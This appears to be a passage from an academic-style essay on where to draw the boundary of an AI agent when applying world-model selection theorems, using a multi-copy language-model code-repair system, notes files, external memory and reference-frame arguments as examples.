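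This seems to put the important knowledge in the model, but the proof assumes that the evidence always reaches the model as the same text. Suppose a model responds identically to two long files that differ by one bracket. If a tool counts the brackets and adds the count to the prompt, the model can respond differently to each file. An assembly can therefore make distinctions that its model can't make alone.

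### The conditions at the model's boundary

The theorems about world models place further conditions on the environment. To check these conditions, we can draw the boundary around the model as it runs in the second worker, the copy that drafts the correction. Its input is its context, and its outputs are text and calls to the test tool. The lead, the other worker, the control loop and the notes file are outside the boundary. The results of this check are inferences from the theorems' definitions, not published findings.

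The worker easily meets some of the conditions. It has at least two possible outputs, and its number of states is finite because it runs on computers with finite storage. Later versions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues also allow its outputs to be random.

The requirement that every state be reachable from every other is harder to meet. Suppose the control loop adds a line to a log at every step and never deletes one. Once the log has forty lines, the worker cannot return to the state in which it had thirty-nine. The proof by Richens and colleagues relies on goals that require attempting the same action n times from the same state, like the repeated pushes on the sticky door. With this log no state recurs, so when n is 2 or more, no policy can achieve either half of an either-or goal. The best achievable chance of success is then zero, so every policy meets the condition on regret,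 and the worker's choice between the halves gives no information.

If nothing in the system reads the log, the state can omit it and consist of the program's code and the latest test results, which do recur when the worker undoes an edit. The state must include the notes file, because the other copies read the notes and act on them. Without the notes, the current state and action would no longer determine the probabilities of the next state. The worker's own context also grows with every call, but this isn't a problem, because the theorem allows a policy to depend on the whole history.

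The worker can't see the other copies' contexts, so it doesn't observe the full state either. Cifuentes's theorem for this case requires goals that refer to the true state. Developers usually reward what a grader can check, such as a report that all tests have passed, and such a goal refers to an observation. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities one could recover from an agent with goals of this kind.

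Whether the environment is stationary depends on whether developers update the other copies. Copies with frozen weights respond to a given context with the same probabilities. Their contexts and notes change during a repair, but these are part of the state, so the transition probabilities stay fixed. If developers keep updating the copies while the system runs, a copy may respond to the same note with different probabilities on Tuesday than on Monday, and the environment is no longer stationary. It is also not stationary while developers train several copies together, because each update to the shared weights changes both the model and its environment.

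Nayebi's weaker assumptions avoid some of these failures. The theorem for fully observed environments helps little, because it still requires stationarity and a way back to every state. The theorems for hidden states require less. Each bet needs only one run from one history, which a tester samples, so it doesn't matter that the log never returns to an earlier state. Hidden contexts aren't a problem either, because the bets refer only to observations.

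For example, a tester could stop the worker at random points in many repairs and ask it to bet on whether the tests would pass after a given series of edits. Suppose that the true probability is at least 0.25 away from 0.5 in half of these bets, and that the worker's average regret over all the bets is 0.02. Nayebi's bound then implies that the worker's average probability of giving the wrong answer in that half is at most 0.02 / (0.5 × 2/3), or 0.06.

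Copies that are still learning remain a problem because the environment in these theorems also has fixed transition probabilities. Counting the copies' current weights as part of the hidden state would make the probabilities fixed again if the updates follow a fixed rule. But low average regret over histories from before an update would guarantee nothing about histories after it.

The narrow boundary also creates a problem for the claim that the same agent recurs in every product. If the scaffold is part of the environment, the model faces a different environment in each product, and low regret in one implies nothing about regret in another. A model that performs well in many products might meet the conditions of a different theorem, by Richens and Everitt, which Richens and colleagues discuss. That theorem shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment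 must have learned a causal world model. Adapting to those changes requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment.

### Long tasks in single steps

A more serious objection is that an assembly can pursue a goal many steps deep while each worker call has only an immediate goal. For example, the lead in the repair system might assign one worker a single edit, check the result, and assign the next edit to a fresh worker. Since even optimal performance on immediate goals reveals no transition probabilities, the assembly's success doesn't require the worker to have a world model. This, too, is an inference from the definitions.

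Suppose the lead assigns the worker an edit that makes a certain test pass. The worker has to choose the edit most likely to work, which it can do without the actual probabilities. It makes the same choice whether the best two edits have a 90% and a 20% chance of working or a 9% and a 2% chance. Only the lead needs the actual probabilities, because it has to decide whether the approach is worth trying at all.

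Some real systems come close to this arrangement. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a workflow in which a main agent divides each stage of a project into small tasks and gives each one to a fresh subagent whose context contains only that task. Each task may still take several steps.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks by treating every move as a separate task. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for twenty disks has 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER made no errors, using fairly small models without extended reasoning.

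Voting made this possible. For each move, MAKER collected answers from the model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the system would almost certainly make a mistake within the first thousand moves. With a required lead of four votes, it would complete all 1,048,575 moves without an error about 99% of the time.

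MAKER shows that an assembly can achieve an extremely deep goal with calls that each handle one step. It isn't a pure case of the objection, however, because each call still has to predict a transition. The next call gets all its information about the puzzle from the previous answer, so each call must work out the position that its own move will produce. This prediction is easy in a puzzle without chance, and it would be unnecessary if a control program moved the disks and reported the new position.

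The objection also depends on which immediate goals the worker gets. Nayebi's bets against lotteries with known odds can recover the probability of an outcome one step ahead. Suppose the lead regularly let workers choose between trying an edit and using a fallback repair with known odds of success, such as seven in ten, and those odds varied widely. Workers would then need to estimate their edits' chances of success to achieve low regret. Splitting a task removes the need for such estimates only if the requests never involve such choices.

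Something also has to choose the steps. In the repair system this is the lead, which runs on the same weights as the workers and has a deep goal of its own. If the lead has low regret, that is evidence about the model after all, provided the other conditions hold. This defence doesn't work for MAKER, because Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance. It also doesn't work if the lead is a different model or an ordinary program.

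### What training would have to supply

A defender of the model can reply that the requests workers receive don't matter. If developers trained the model on long tasks that it had to complete by itself, it needed a world model to do well on them. Frozen weights preserve the policy it learned, so it would still have that world model when a lead asks it for a single edit. The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns what a policy would do if given deep goals, whether or not anyone gives it any.

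This reply is sound only if the model achieved low regret on deep goals in training, and merely practising on long tasks doesn't guarantee that. The goals must also depend on the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues think that many sets of tasks besides their own either-or goals would also work.

Cifuentes proves that simpler goals are enough for a deterministic policy. A tester can ask the robot at the sticky door to choose between the door opening on both of the next two pushes and staying shut on all of the next s pushes. If the door opens with probability 0.3, it opens twice in a row with probability 0.09, stays shut six times in a row with probability about 0.12, and stays shut seven times in a row with probability about 0.08. An optimal robot therefore changes its choice between s = 6 and s = 7, from which the tester can infer that the probability of the door opening is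 between about 0.29 and 0.32. Long programming tasks may contain equivalent choices, but somebody would have to show that they do.

Low regret in training implies a world model of the training environment, which probably didn't include this hotel's booking program. Dalla Riva proves that a model can be optimal on its training data and still merge states it needs to distinguish after deployment. In the paper's experiments, small models trained on English, French and German had a higher loss on Italian and Finnish, and higher still on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script.

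The reply fails for the workers if developers trained the model inside an assembly that already split its tasks into single steps, because the workers then faced only immediate goals in training too. It can also fail for a cheaper model trained to imitate the original on single-step requests, because the theorems don't require that model to keep everything the original encoded.

A tester could examine the worker's model directly. The procedure of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's first action for each goal, so the model doesn't have to carry out the long tasks. The tester could give a series of deep either-or goals to fresh copies started from the same prompt, then compare the resulting estimates with known transition probabilities. Accurate estimates would show that the model encodes these probabilities, even if no request in the repair system depends on them. Inaccurate estimates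 would be harder to interpret, because an agent can have a good world model and still plan badly with it, as Richens and colleagues point out.

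## The view that only the whole assembly is the unit

The hotel that reported the extra night sends a bug report and gets back a corrected program, without seeing the assignments, notes or edits that led to it. Whether the correction works depends on every part of the system that produced it, so on this view the agent is the whole assembly: the model, the control loop, the notes file, the test tool and all three copies.

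The proofs are compatible with this view. The procedure of Richens and colleagues uses only a policy's choices, so it works the same way whether a network, a table or a committee made them. A theorem about every low-regret policy therefore also covers policies produced by many parts working together.

Some engineers describe these systems as wholes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the memory, tools and control code around language models, locates a system's "operative intelligence" in all of these parts together with the model's parameters. It draws on Norman's account of cognitive artifacts, in which a well-arranged environment does some of the searching and choosing that a person would otherwise do. But the theorems apply to the assembly only if it has a policy, and this description doesn't establish that it has one.

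### One function from many parts

A short argument supplies the policy. Let s_t stand for everything that the parts carry into step t, such as the contexts, the notes file and the state of the control loop. Let o_t be the input that arrives from outside, a_t the output that leaves the assembly, and g the goal. One step of the whole machine is then

(a_t, s_{t+1}) = F(s_t, o_t, g).

F covers all the model calls, file edits and test runs between receiving an input and sending an output. For now, suppose that nothing in it is random. If the assembly always starts from the same s_0, then its first output depends only on o_0 and g, and so does s_1. The second output depends on s_1, o_1 and g, and therefore only on o_0, o_1 and g. Repeating the substitution gives

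a_t = π(o_0, o_1, …, o_t; g).

The internal state no longer appears, and the remaining function has the form of a policy. For example, suppose the hotel complains again a month after the first repair and the loop has kept the notes file. The second correction depends on the notes, but the notes depend only on the first exchange, so the second correction is a function of the two complaints and the program versions that came with them.

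For a single request, Yang and colleagues' definition of an agentic system makes this precise. In it, the control code is deterministic between calls, and each model or tool is a fixed function. One of their examples is a system that calls a second generator to summarise its working text whenever the text gets too long. The early text disappears, but the complete run still computes one function of the original input. In another, a prover drafts proofs and a verifier accepts them, rejects them or sends the prover a list of unproved subgoals. The whole system takes a statement and returns a verdict. The random seeds for the drafts are part of the input, so the same input always leads to the same verdict.

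Most deployed systems draw fresh random numbers instead. The unrolled policy then gives a probability for each possible output, and the history has to include past outputs as well as inputs. Suppose the lead tosses a coin at the start, writes either "brief replies" or "full replies" in the notes, and follows the note from then on. The first reply is brief half the time, and if it is brief, the second will be too. The outer history still fixes the probability of the next output at every step, so the assembly has a policy, but only the versions of the theorems that allow random policies apply to it.

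### Closed and open assemblies

The substitution works on two conditions. The parts must start from a fixed state or one drawn from a fixed probability distribution, and they must interact with the world only through the outer interface. An assembly that meets both conditions is *closed*.

The repair system is closed if the hotel's program arrives as text, the tests run on a private copy, and the notes file starts empty. It is open if one of the tests contacts a live payment service, because the service's reply can change the correction without appearing in the outer history.

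*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for describing agents built on language models, draws a similar line informally. It counts live Wikipedia as part of the environment because other users may change it, but counts an offline copy that only the agent can write to as internal memory. Likewise, it treats running code in the agent's own virtual environment as an internal action and running it on an external machine as an external one.

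The framework's second test is whether the parts depend on one another. The framework treats a prompt that proposes answers and a prompt that evaluates them as one agent if their designers made them for each other, and perhaps as two if each is useful alone. The unrolling argument doesn't need this test, because two programs that were never meant to work together still form one function if they are closed.

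A leak can also make the theorems' measure of success meaningless. If the lamp in the T-shaped maze is covered, a policy that has only the camera's images can succeed at most half the time, so V* is 0.5. A robot that also has a radio that receives the exit's position always succeeds, so its regret is (0.5 − 1) / 0.5, or −1. The proofs assume that no policy does better than V*, so they don't apply to a robot whose stated interface omits its radio.

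Web search is a common leak of this kind. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a system that searches the web over many steps before answering, on public sets of medical exam questions. On one of these, MedMCQA, it answered 72.5% correctly without web search and 87.3% with it. Some of this gain came from ordinary research. But for nearly a quarter of the questions the system retrieved a page that gave the answer, and in most of those cases its accuracy was about 97.5%. If the search engine is inside the assembly, the same question can get a different answer next month because somebody has taken down a page, so the score describes the assembly together with the state of the web on the day of the test.

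Searching can also change the web. According to the forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, which discusses an observation by Anthropic, some shopping sites automatically turn each search query into a permanent public page. When agents attempt the same test question in repeated runs, their searches leave pages containing guesses and partial solutions, which later agents come across. One agent's output correctly identified such pages as traces of earlier agents. The post compares the pages to ants' scent trails. Because of these pages, later runs start from a different state than the first, even if engineers reset everything on their own computers.

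Memory shared between users causes the same problem inside one organisation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, give the example of a hospital database. User A asks how many patients there were last year, and the system correctly answers zero. User B asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past twelve months, and gets the correct answer, two. The system stores this explanation. User C then asks A's question in the same words and gets two, which is wrong. C's own history is identical to A's, so no function of a single user's history can produce both answers.

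In the experiments with GPT-4o, an earlier user's harmless message changed the result in 57% to 71% of later runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers had chosen messages that could mislead and tasks that the system otherwise solved, so these figures show how strong the effect can be, not how common it is. Rewriting each exchange before storing it reduced the rate from 57% to 6% for a shared chat workspace, but only from 71% to 33% for one of the clinical databases, where the memory also contained code.

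Redrawing the interface can close such an assembly again. If search queries count as outputs and the pages as inputs, the search engine is part of the environment, and everything the parts receive is in the history. The environment must then be stationary, but the web is not. If the messages of all users form one history, the hospital's assembly has a policy again. But that policy belongs to a unit that serves the whole hospital, and a tester who sees only one user's messages can't measure the policy's regret.

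### A world model with no fixed address

The theorem of Richens and colleagues, or its extension to random policies, shows that an assembly's policy determines a world model if the assembly is closed, has low regret on deep goals, and operates in an environment that meets the other conditions. It doesn't show which part of the assembly contains the model, and in some systems that part is clearly not the neural network.

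In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a Python program that simulates a game, using the game's rules and some sample games. A conventional planner then chose moves by trying out continuations in the simulator. The researchers tested this system on ten games, four of which they had invented, and it matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine.

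*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same language model on both sides. In Connect Four, the simulator and planner won 29 games and lost one against the model that had written the simulator. The planner uses only the simulator during play, not the neural network that wrote it, so a boundary around the network alone would leave out the part that predicts the results of moves.

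Aguilar Martín's other experiments count against the argument that the network must have had the world model first because it wrote the simulator. In these tests, the model translated the rules in its prompt but never recovered a missing rule from examples of play, even when the examples included positions where the rule mattered. Much of the information about the game in the simulator therefore came from the written rules.

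Finding a simulator inside an assembly doesn't show that the simulator is accurate where it needs to be. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A simulator that lacked the rule could predict every move in a sample of random games if the rule decided none of them. The chance of that is (1 − 0.025)^N for N games, or about 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. The simulator was right about at least 98% of the positions that the planner examined, but the planner still scored only 40.4% against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% in a fair match. The assembly's performance on demanding goals was a better guide to what the simulator lacked than the simulator's accuracy on ordinary positions.

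### The notes file as memory

Nayebi's memory theorem can sometimes locate information by elimination. Suppose that many hotels use the repair system, and that each writes again some weeks after its first repair with the same message, "the total is still wrong". The first fault involved leap years for some hotels and time zones for others, and the most promising edit depends on which it was. Each copy starts with a fresh context, so apart from the notes it has only the new message and its standard prompt.

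A tester draws pairs of these histories at random, along with bets on whether a given edit will solve the problem. In 30% of the draws, the context without the notes is the same for both histories even though they require opposite bets, each with a margin γ of at least 0.25. If this context were the assembly's whole memory, its pair-regret would be 0.1 or more by Nayebi's bound. The tester measures 0.02, so the assembly must keep information that distinguishes the histories somewhere else. If only the notes file lasts from one complaint to the next, that information must be in the file.

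The same bound gives a minimum for the file's contribution. With a pair-regret of 0.02, the complete memory can confuse the histories in at most 6% of draws. The context alone confuses them in 30%, so the file must separate them in at least 24% of draws, which is four-fifths of those the context alone confuses.

This reasoning depends on how complete the tester's list of places where information could be is. A log that the control loop reads, or an old context that somebody forgot to delete, would explain the low regret equally well. The theorem also treats memory as a function of the history, so the calculation assumes that the copies write the same notes given the same history.

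If we draw the boundary around a single copy, the notes become an observation, because the copy receives their text as part of its input. The theorem compares only histories with the same last observation, so it no longer covers pairs that left different notes, including the pairs that showed the file working as memory. The machine and its answers are unchanged, but the unit inside the new boundary doesn't need to remember the first repair because it can read about it.

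Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have deliberately moved the boundary in this way. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) divide an agent into memory bits and a learner that sees those bits along with its ordinary observations. In one version, the learner has extra actions that change the bits. With enough bits, the best policy for a learner that has no memory of its own makes the whole agent behave optimally. *The act of remembering* (2020) extends the idea and reports that how well agents learn to use external memory depends largely on how designers structure it.

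With the narrower boundary, the assembly's need for memory becomes the inner unit's need to choose the right things to write, which is still difficult. The worker that repairs the leap-year fault has to record it in the notes before anyone knows that the hotel will complain again. If it writes nothing, the worker that receives the second complaint has no notes on the fault.

### Traces as memory

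In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) keep the boundary around the learner and ask how much of its memory the environment can replace. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that a different observation occurred earlier. Their example is a reader, Alice, who folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees the folded page, she can be certain she saw it unfolded before.

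Their Artifact Reduction Theorem says that a history with an artifact contains something redundant. Let H be a history with more than one observation and at least one artifact. Then there is a shorter sequence H′, with one observation fewer, such that

I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′),

where O_{t+1} is the next observation and I is again mutual information. The proof removes the earlier observation that the artifact guarantees. The full history's information about O_{t+1} is the information in H′ plus whatever the removed observation adds to it. Since the artifact in H′ already determines the removed observation, it adds nothing. This step takes the artifact to fix when the earlier observation happened as well as what it was. Further artifacts allow further removals as long as they refer to different observations.

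The theorem doesn't establish whether a learner will use the redundancy. To test this, Martin and colleagues compare an environment that has artifacts with an *artifactless copy*. The copy has the same observations, actions, rewards and layout, but enough randomness that no observation makes an earlier one certain. A learner externalises memory if every learner of the same design with equal or less capacity does worse in the copy. In practice, the researchers look for a smaller learner that does at least as well with artifacts as a larger one does without them. The difference in capacity is an upper limit on how much memory the environment has replaced.

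Capacity here means the number of weights the learner can adjust. The learners choose each action from the current observation alone, so capacity isn't memory in Nayebi's sense of distinctions between histories.

The experiments took place on a grid of 13 × 13 cells. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, 8 on each side, and the learner sees its own cell and the eight around it as one image of 24 × 24 pixels. It can move in four directions and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. It sees neither the goal nor the walls. In the control condition the floor has only the faint patterns. In the others, the researchers added one of the following:

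- the shortest path to the goal
- a path eight steps longer
- a misleading path that turns away before the goal
- a random path
- a set of geometric landmarks
- a trail that the learner itself leaves behind and that gradually fades.

Martin and colleagues tested two kinds of learner, with thirty runs in each setting. Linear Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action as a weighted sum of pixels. It had 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per action, and the smaller versions received only the middle of the image. DQN makes the same estimate with a neural network. The network had two or three layers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 units each and received the whole image. The average total rewards for linear Q-learning were as follows.

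| Weights per action | No path | Shortest | Longer | Misleading | Random | Landmarks | Own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 553 | 335 | 146 | 193 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,655 | 3,134 | 3,900 | 2,368 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 8,896 | 7,346 | 8,292 | 7,657 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 8,874 | 9,143 | 8,102 | 7,475 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 9,258 | 9,553 | 9,005 | 8,509 | 8,085 |

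The shortest path had the clearest effect. With it, a learner with 16 weights per action earned over three times as much as one with 64 weights per action and no path, so the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. Telling all 169 cells apart would take at least 169 weights, but with the path in view, a few pixels are enough to indicate a good direction.

The other fixed marks helped less. For linear learners, Martin and colleagues count three cases of externalised memory with the longer path, two with the misleading path, two with the random path, and one with the landmarks. At 16 weights, the random path and the landmarks made almost no difference.

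DQN also externalised memory with the shortest path. In a network with three layers of 16 units, for example, the average reward rose from 3,658 to 4,313. In the smallest two-layer network, it rose only from 406 to 414. DQN externalised memory in two cases with the longer path, two with the landmarks, one with the random path and none with the misleading path.

The fading trail is the closest of these to a notes file, because it is the only case in which the learner made the marks itself. It also has the weakest evidence. The researchers left DQN out of this experiment because it couldn't learn a good policy while the environment kept changing. Linear Q-learning passed the test at 256 weights, but at 400 weights the result reached only the 0.11 significance level. The learners with 16 and 64 weights earned slightly more with the trail than without it, but didn't pass the test.

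The one success also depends on an odd baseline. The 256-weight learner with a trail beat only one larger learner without a trail, the one with 400 weights, and that learner had done worse than the 256-weight learner without a trail. The 576-weight learner without a trail still earned more than the 256-weight learner with one.

The fixed marks may help for a reason other than memory. They were there before the learner arrived, so they contain no record of what it did. A painted path may work as a signpost, and landmarks may make the cells easier to tell apart. Martin and colleagues argue that such marks still function as external memory, and suggest that reading matters more than writing in learning to navigate. Either way, the results show that a small learner can perform as well as a larger one if its surroundings suit it, so an assembly's success is poor evidence of how much its model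 has to hold.

### Firms, users and unused printers

If any closed collection of parts can be the agent, the view may count too many things as agents. A firm takes in orders and sends out goods. A chatbot and its user together take in questions and produce answers. The firm and the chatbot-user pair seem to qualify as easily as the repair system.

A defender can answer that having a policy is a very low standard, and that the theorems apply only to units that also have low regret. A vending machine has a policy, since it maps coins and button presses to snacks, but it would fail at almost any goal it was given. Most firms would fail too, because they are set up for a few goals and would refuse or do badly at most others.

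Some firms might qualify on a narrower range of goals. Suppose a retailer can reliably predict whether more than three of its next ten price cuts will raise sales, and does equally well for other numbers. One could then work out from its decisions how its customers respond to price cuts. The knowledge may be in a spreadsheet, in an analyst's head or spread across several departments. Saying that the firm has a partial world model in this sense is as reasonable as saying that it knows its customers.

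A chatbot and its user usually don't form a closed system, however competent they are together, because the user reads the news, phones colleagues and has a lifetime of experience that differs from the next user's. We could close the pair by isolating one particular user for the length of a test. But suppose that user is a doctor who makes every diagnosis, and the chatbot only corrects the spelling. The pair has low regret on medical questions, so a theorem's conclusion may hold for the pair, but it would be a mistake to infer that the chatbot understands medicine. The theorem doesn't support that inference, though it doesn't rule it out either.

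Requiring competence also doesn't exclude parts that do nothing. If we add an unused printer to the repair system, the system's inputs, outputs and regret stay the same, so the enlarged unit meets the conditions as well as the original did. The theorems therefore never establish that one assembly is the right unit.

The theorems also do not rule out smaller units. The lead may have low regret on its own deep goals, and if so, it qualifies along with the assembly that contains it. The claim that *only* the whole assembly qualifies needs a separate argument about each part. That argument is easy to make for the Connect Four system. The simulator returns positions but never chooses a move, and the planner cannot search without a simulator, so neither can play the game alone.

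## The view that the boundary depends on the observer, and attempts to find it by test

The repair system qualifies under the theorems with or without an unused printer attached, and the lead copy inside it may qualify too. One response is that no boundary is privileged. An observer draws one for some purpose, and a theorem then holds or fails for the unit inside it. On this view, a hotel manager who wonders whether the next repair will work can treat the whole assembly as the agent, and an engineer debugging the second worker can treat everything outside that worker's context as its environment, without either being mistaken.

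### Moving a step across the boundary

The clearest mathematical support for this view comes from reinforcement learning. Programs that learn to play old video games usually shrink each screen image before a neural network processes it. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) points out that we can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program behaves the same either way, but the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable future reward from each state, is different because the states are full images in one description and shrunken images in the other.

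Many proofs about learning assume *realizability*, meaning that the learner's candidate functions include the optimal value function. Jiang shows that this assumption can hold on one boundary and fail on another. The example has two equally common situations and one action, which earns a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. In the repair system, the situations could be complaints about leap years and complaints about time zones, and the action could be a ready-made patch that fixes only leap-year faults. A filter shortens every complaint to "the total is wrong" before it reaches the learner. The learner's only candidate function predicts a success rate of 0.5 for every complaint.

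If the filter belongs to the environment, there is only one kind of complaint. The patch works half the time, so the prediction is right and realizability holds. If it belongs to the agent, there are two kinds, and the patch's true success rates on them are 1 and 0. The learner has no function with those values, so realizability fails.

A more forgiving theorem doesn't remove the problem. In this setting, a standard guarantee is that the learned policy earns on average at least

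v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here v* is the best achievable average reward, C depends on how well the data cover the available actions, and ε is the error from limited data. The last term, ε_approx, is the average squared distance between the true success rates and the closest function the learner has. With one action and unlimited data, C is 1 and ε is 0. The patch succeeds half the time whether the filter is counted as inside or outside the agent. Counting it as outside makes ε_approx 0 and the guarantee 0.5. Counting it as inside raises ε_approx to 0.25 and lowers the guarantee to −0.5, which holds trivially because no reward is negative.

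Counting the filter as part of the agent or not also changes regret, as it did with the camera unit of the robot in the T-shaped maze. Suppose a second patch fixes only time-zone faults. A learner that always applies the leap-year patch has a regret of 0.5 if the agent includes the filter and zero if it doesn't.

Jiang's list of boundary-dependent quantities explains the difference. It includes the optimal policy and its value, V*, but not the average reward, V, of a fixed policy from a given starting distribution, because anyone can estimate V by running the system, without deciding where the agent begins. Observers who draw different boundaries therefore disagree only on V* in the formula for regret, (V* − V)/V*.

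Engineers may also be unable to determine V* from the system's records. If every complaint is worded differently, a patch that works on half of them according to a hidden rule leaves the same kind of record as one that works on half at random, but another policy could have done better only in the first case. Jiang proves a similar result for realizability. For any sample size, there are problems in which no procedure can do appreciably better than guessing whether realizability holds. This limit doesn't apply if engineers can return the system to the same state and try again. But what counts as the same state depends on the boundary too, since restoring a computer's entire memory also restores its random-number generator.

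One extreme boundary lets the agent observe that generator's internal state. The state determines every later "random" event in a simulation, so nothing is random for this agent, and its optimal policy can use every outcome in advance. In one of Jiang's constructions, an ordinary player should steer towards a final gamble with good odds. A player that can foresee the outcome wins any gamble, so it has no reason to seek good odds, and a learner that imitates it may learn nothing useful. This boundary is mathematically legitimate but a poor choice. If we measured regret against such a player, almost every realistic unit would do badly, and the selection theorems would have little to apply to.

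Some guarantees do not need a boundary. Jiang restates the assumptions as averages over data that the learner's own policies could produce, and compares the learner with the policy of a suitable function from the learner's own set instead of with v*. In the example with one patch, the new guarantee is 0.5 whichever side of the boundary the filter is on. A selection theorem might avoid the problem in a similar way, by comparing a unit with a fixed list of rival policies, but it would need a new proof.

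### Reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from optimal values to agency itself. They start from four conditions, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that checking each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

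On the boundary, Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's work and an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that we could count as part of the person or not. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. A system's behaviour doesn't settle what its goal is, because the behaviour fits too many goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. The last condition, adaptation, depends on what counts as adjustment. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame.

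This conclusion is plausible but weaker than it sounds, because a measurement can require a frame and still give the same result in every frame. The broken thermostat never changes its output, so it fails to adapt on both readings of adaptation and isn't an agent, whatever goal we assign it. The paper claims only that frames disagree about the sources of action and about adaptation in some or many cases, so there may still be systems on which every reasonable frame agrees.

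The boundary condition also differs from the others because choosing a boundary means choosing which system to ask about. A parcel weighs more with its wrapping than without it, but this doesn't make weight a matter of opinion. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that readers may see this difference, but reply that their case rests on all four conditions.

They also call the choices arbitrary, which doesn't follow from somebody having to make them. They leave open which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, but suggest predictive or explanatory power as a candidate. If that principle worked, the choice would no longer be arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

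Much of this doesn't matter for the selection theorems. The theorem of Richens and colleagues specifies its goals in advance, and it doesn't depend on where actions originate or whether the policy ever changes. An observer has to supply a boundary, with its interface and a description of the environment's states, but whether the policy's failure rate is at most δ is then a matter of fact.

### Beliefs that an observer may attribute

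Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the observer part of the theory. They keep Conant and Ashby's idea that successful regulation involves a model, but define "model" differently. Their setting has discrete time steps and no randomness.

The agent is a *Moore machine*. It has a set X of internal states, and a function r gives its action r(x) in state x. Another function, u, gives its next state u(x, s) after it receives the sensor value s. The environment has a set Y of states and a function that takes its current state and the agent's action and returns its next state and a sensor value. The agent and environment together form a closed system whose state is a pair (x, y).

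The observer specifies a *good set* G, which contains the pairs in which things are as they should be. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty part of G that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. For each agent state x, the observer can then define

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R },

the environment states that can accompany x within R.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these sets change over time as a careful reasoner's beliefs would. If someone knows that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x), takes the action r(x) and receives s, they can work out which environment states are still possible. The set for the agent's next state, ψ(u(x, s)), contains all of these states. It may also contain others, as if the person had forgotten something. This gives the theorem that an agent is a good regulator with the sets G and R exactly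 when an observer can interpret it, through ψ, as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently, and always believing that its goal is met.

A simplified version of the repair system shows what happens on two nested boundaries. A hotel sends a series of complaints, all caused by the same kind of fault, f, which is either L (leap years) or T (time zones). The notes file contains one letter, n, also L or T. Each fresh copy of the model starts with an empty context, reads the letter into its context c, drafts the matching edit, and is then replaced by another fresh copy. The system's state is (c, n, f), which has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible values. The state is in the good set if the context is empty or matches the fault, because then no copy is about to draft the wrong edit.

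One regulating set has four members:

(empty, L, L), (L, L, L), (empty, T, T), (T, T, T).

The system alternates forever between the first two or between the last two.

Suppose first that the agent is the current copy together with the notes file, so that the environment contains only the fault. When the context is empty and the file contains L, L is the only fault in the regulating set. The observer can interpret this agent as believing that the fault concerns leap years.

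Now suppose the agent is only the copy, and the file is part of the environment. When the context is empty, the regulating set allows the file and the fault to be both L or both T. The observer can interpret the copy as believing that the file is right, whichever letter it contains, but as having no opinion about the fault. The copy forms an opinion about the fault only when it reads the file. Before then, the wider unit has a belief about the hotel's program that the copy lacks, and the theorem permits both interpretations.

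Fixing the boundary doesn't determine the copy's beliefs either. The first two members of the regulating set form a smaller regulating set. An observer interested only in leap-year faults could use this smaller set and interpret the copy as believing, before it has read anything, that the fault is L.

Virgo and colleagues emphasise that their theorem permits such interpretations but doesn't require them. Their trivial example is a doorstop, which has one state and does its job by existing. An observer can attribute to it the permanent belief that the door is in an acceptable state, but has little reason to take this belief seriously. At the other extreme, a detective rules out suspects as clues come in. The detective's state changes with the evidence, so the attributed beliefs do too.

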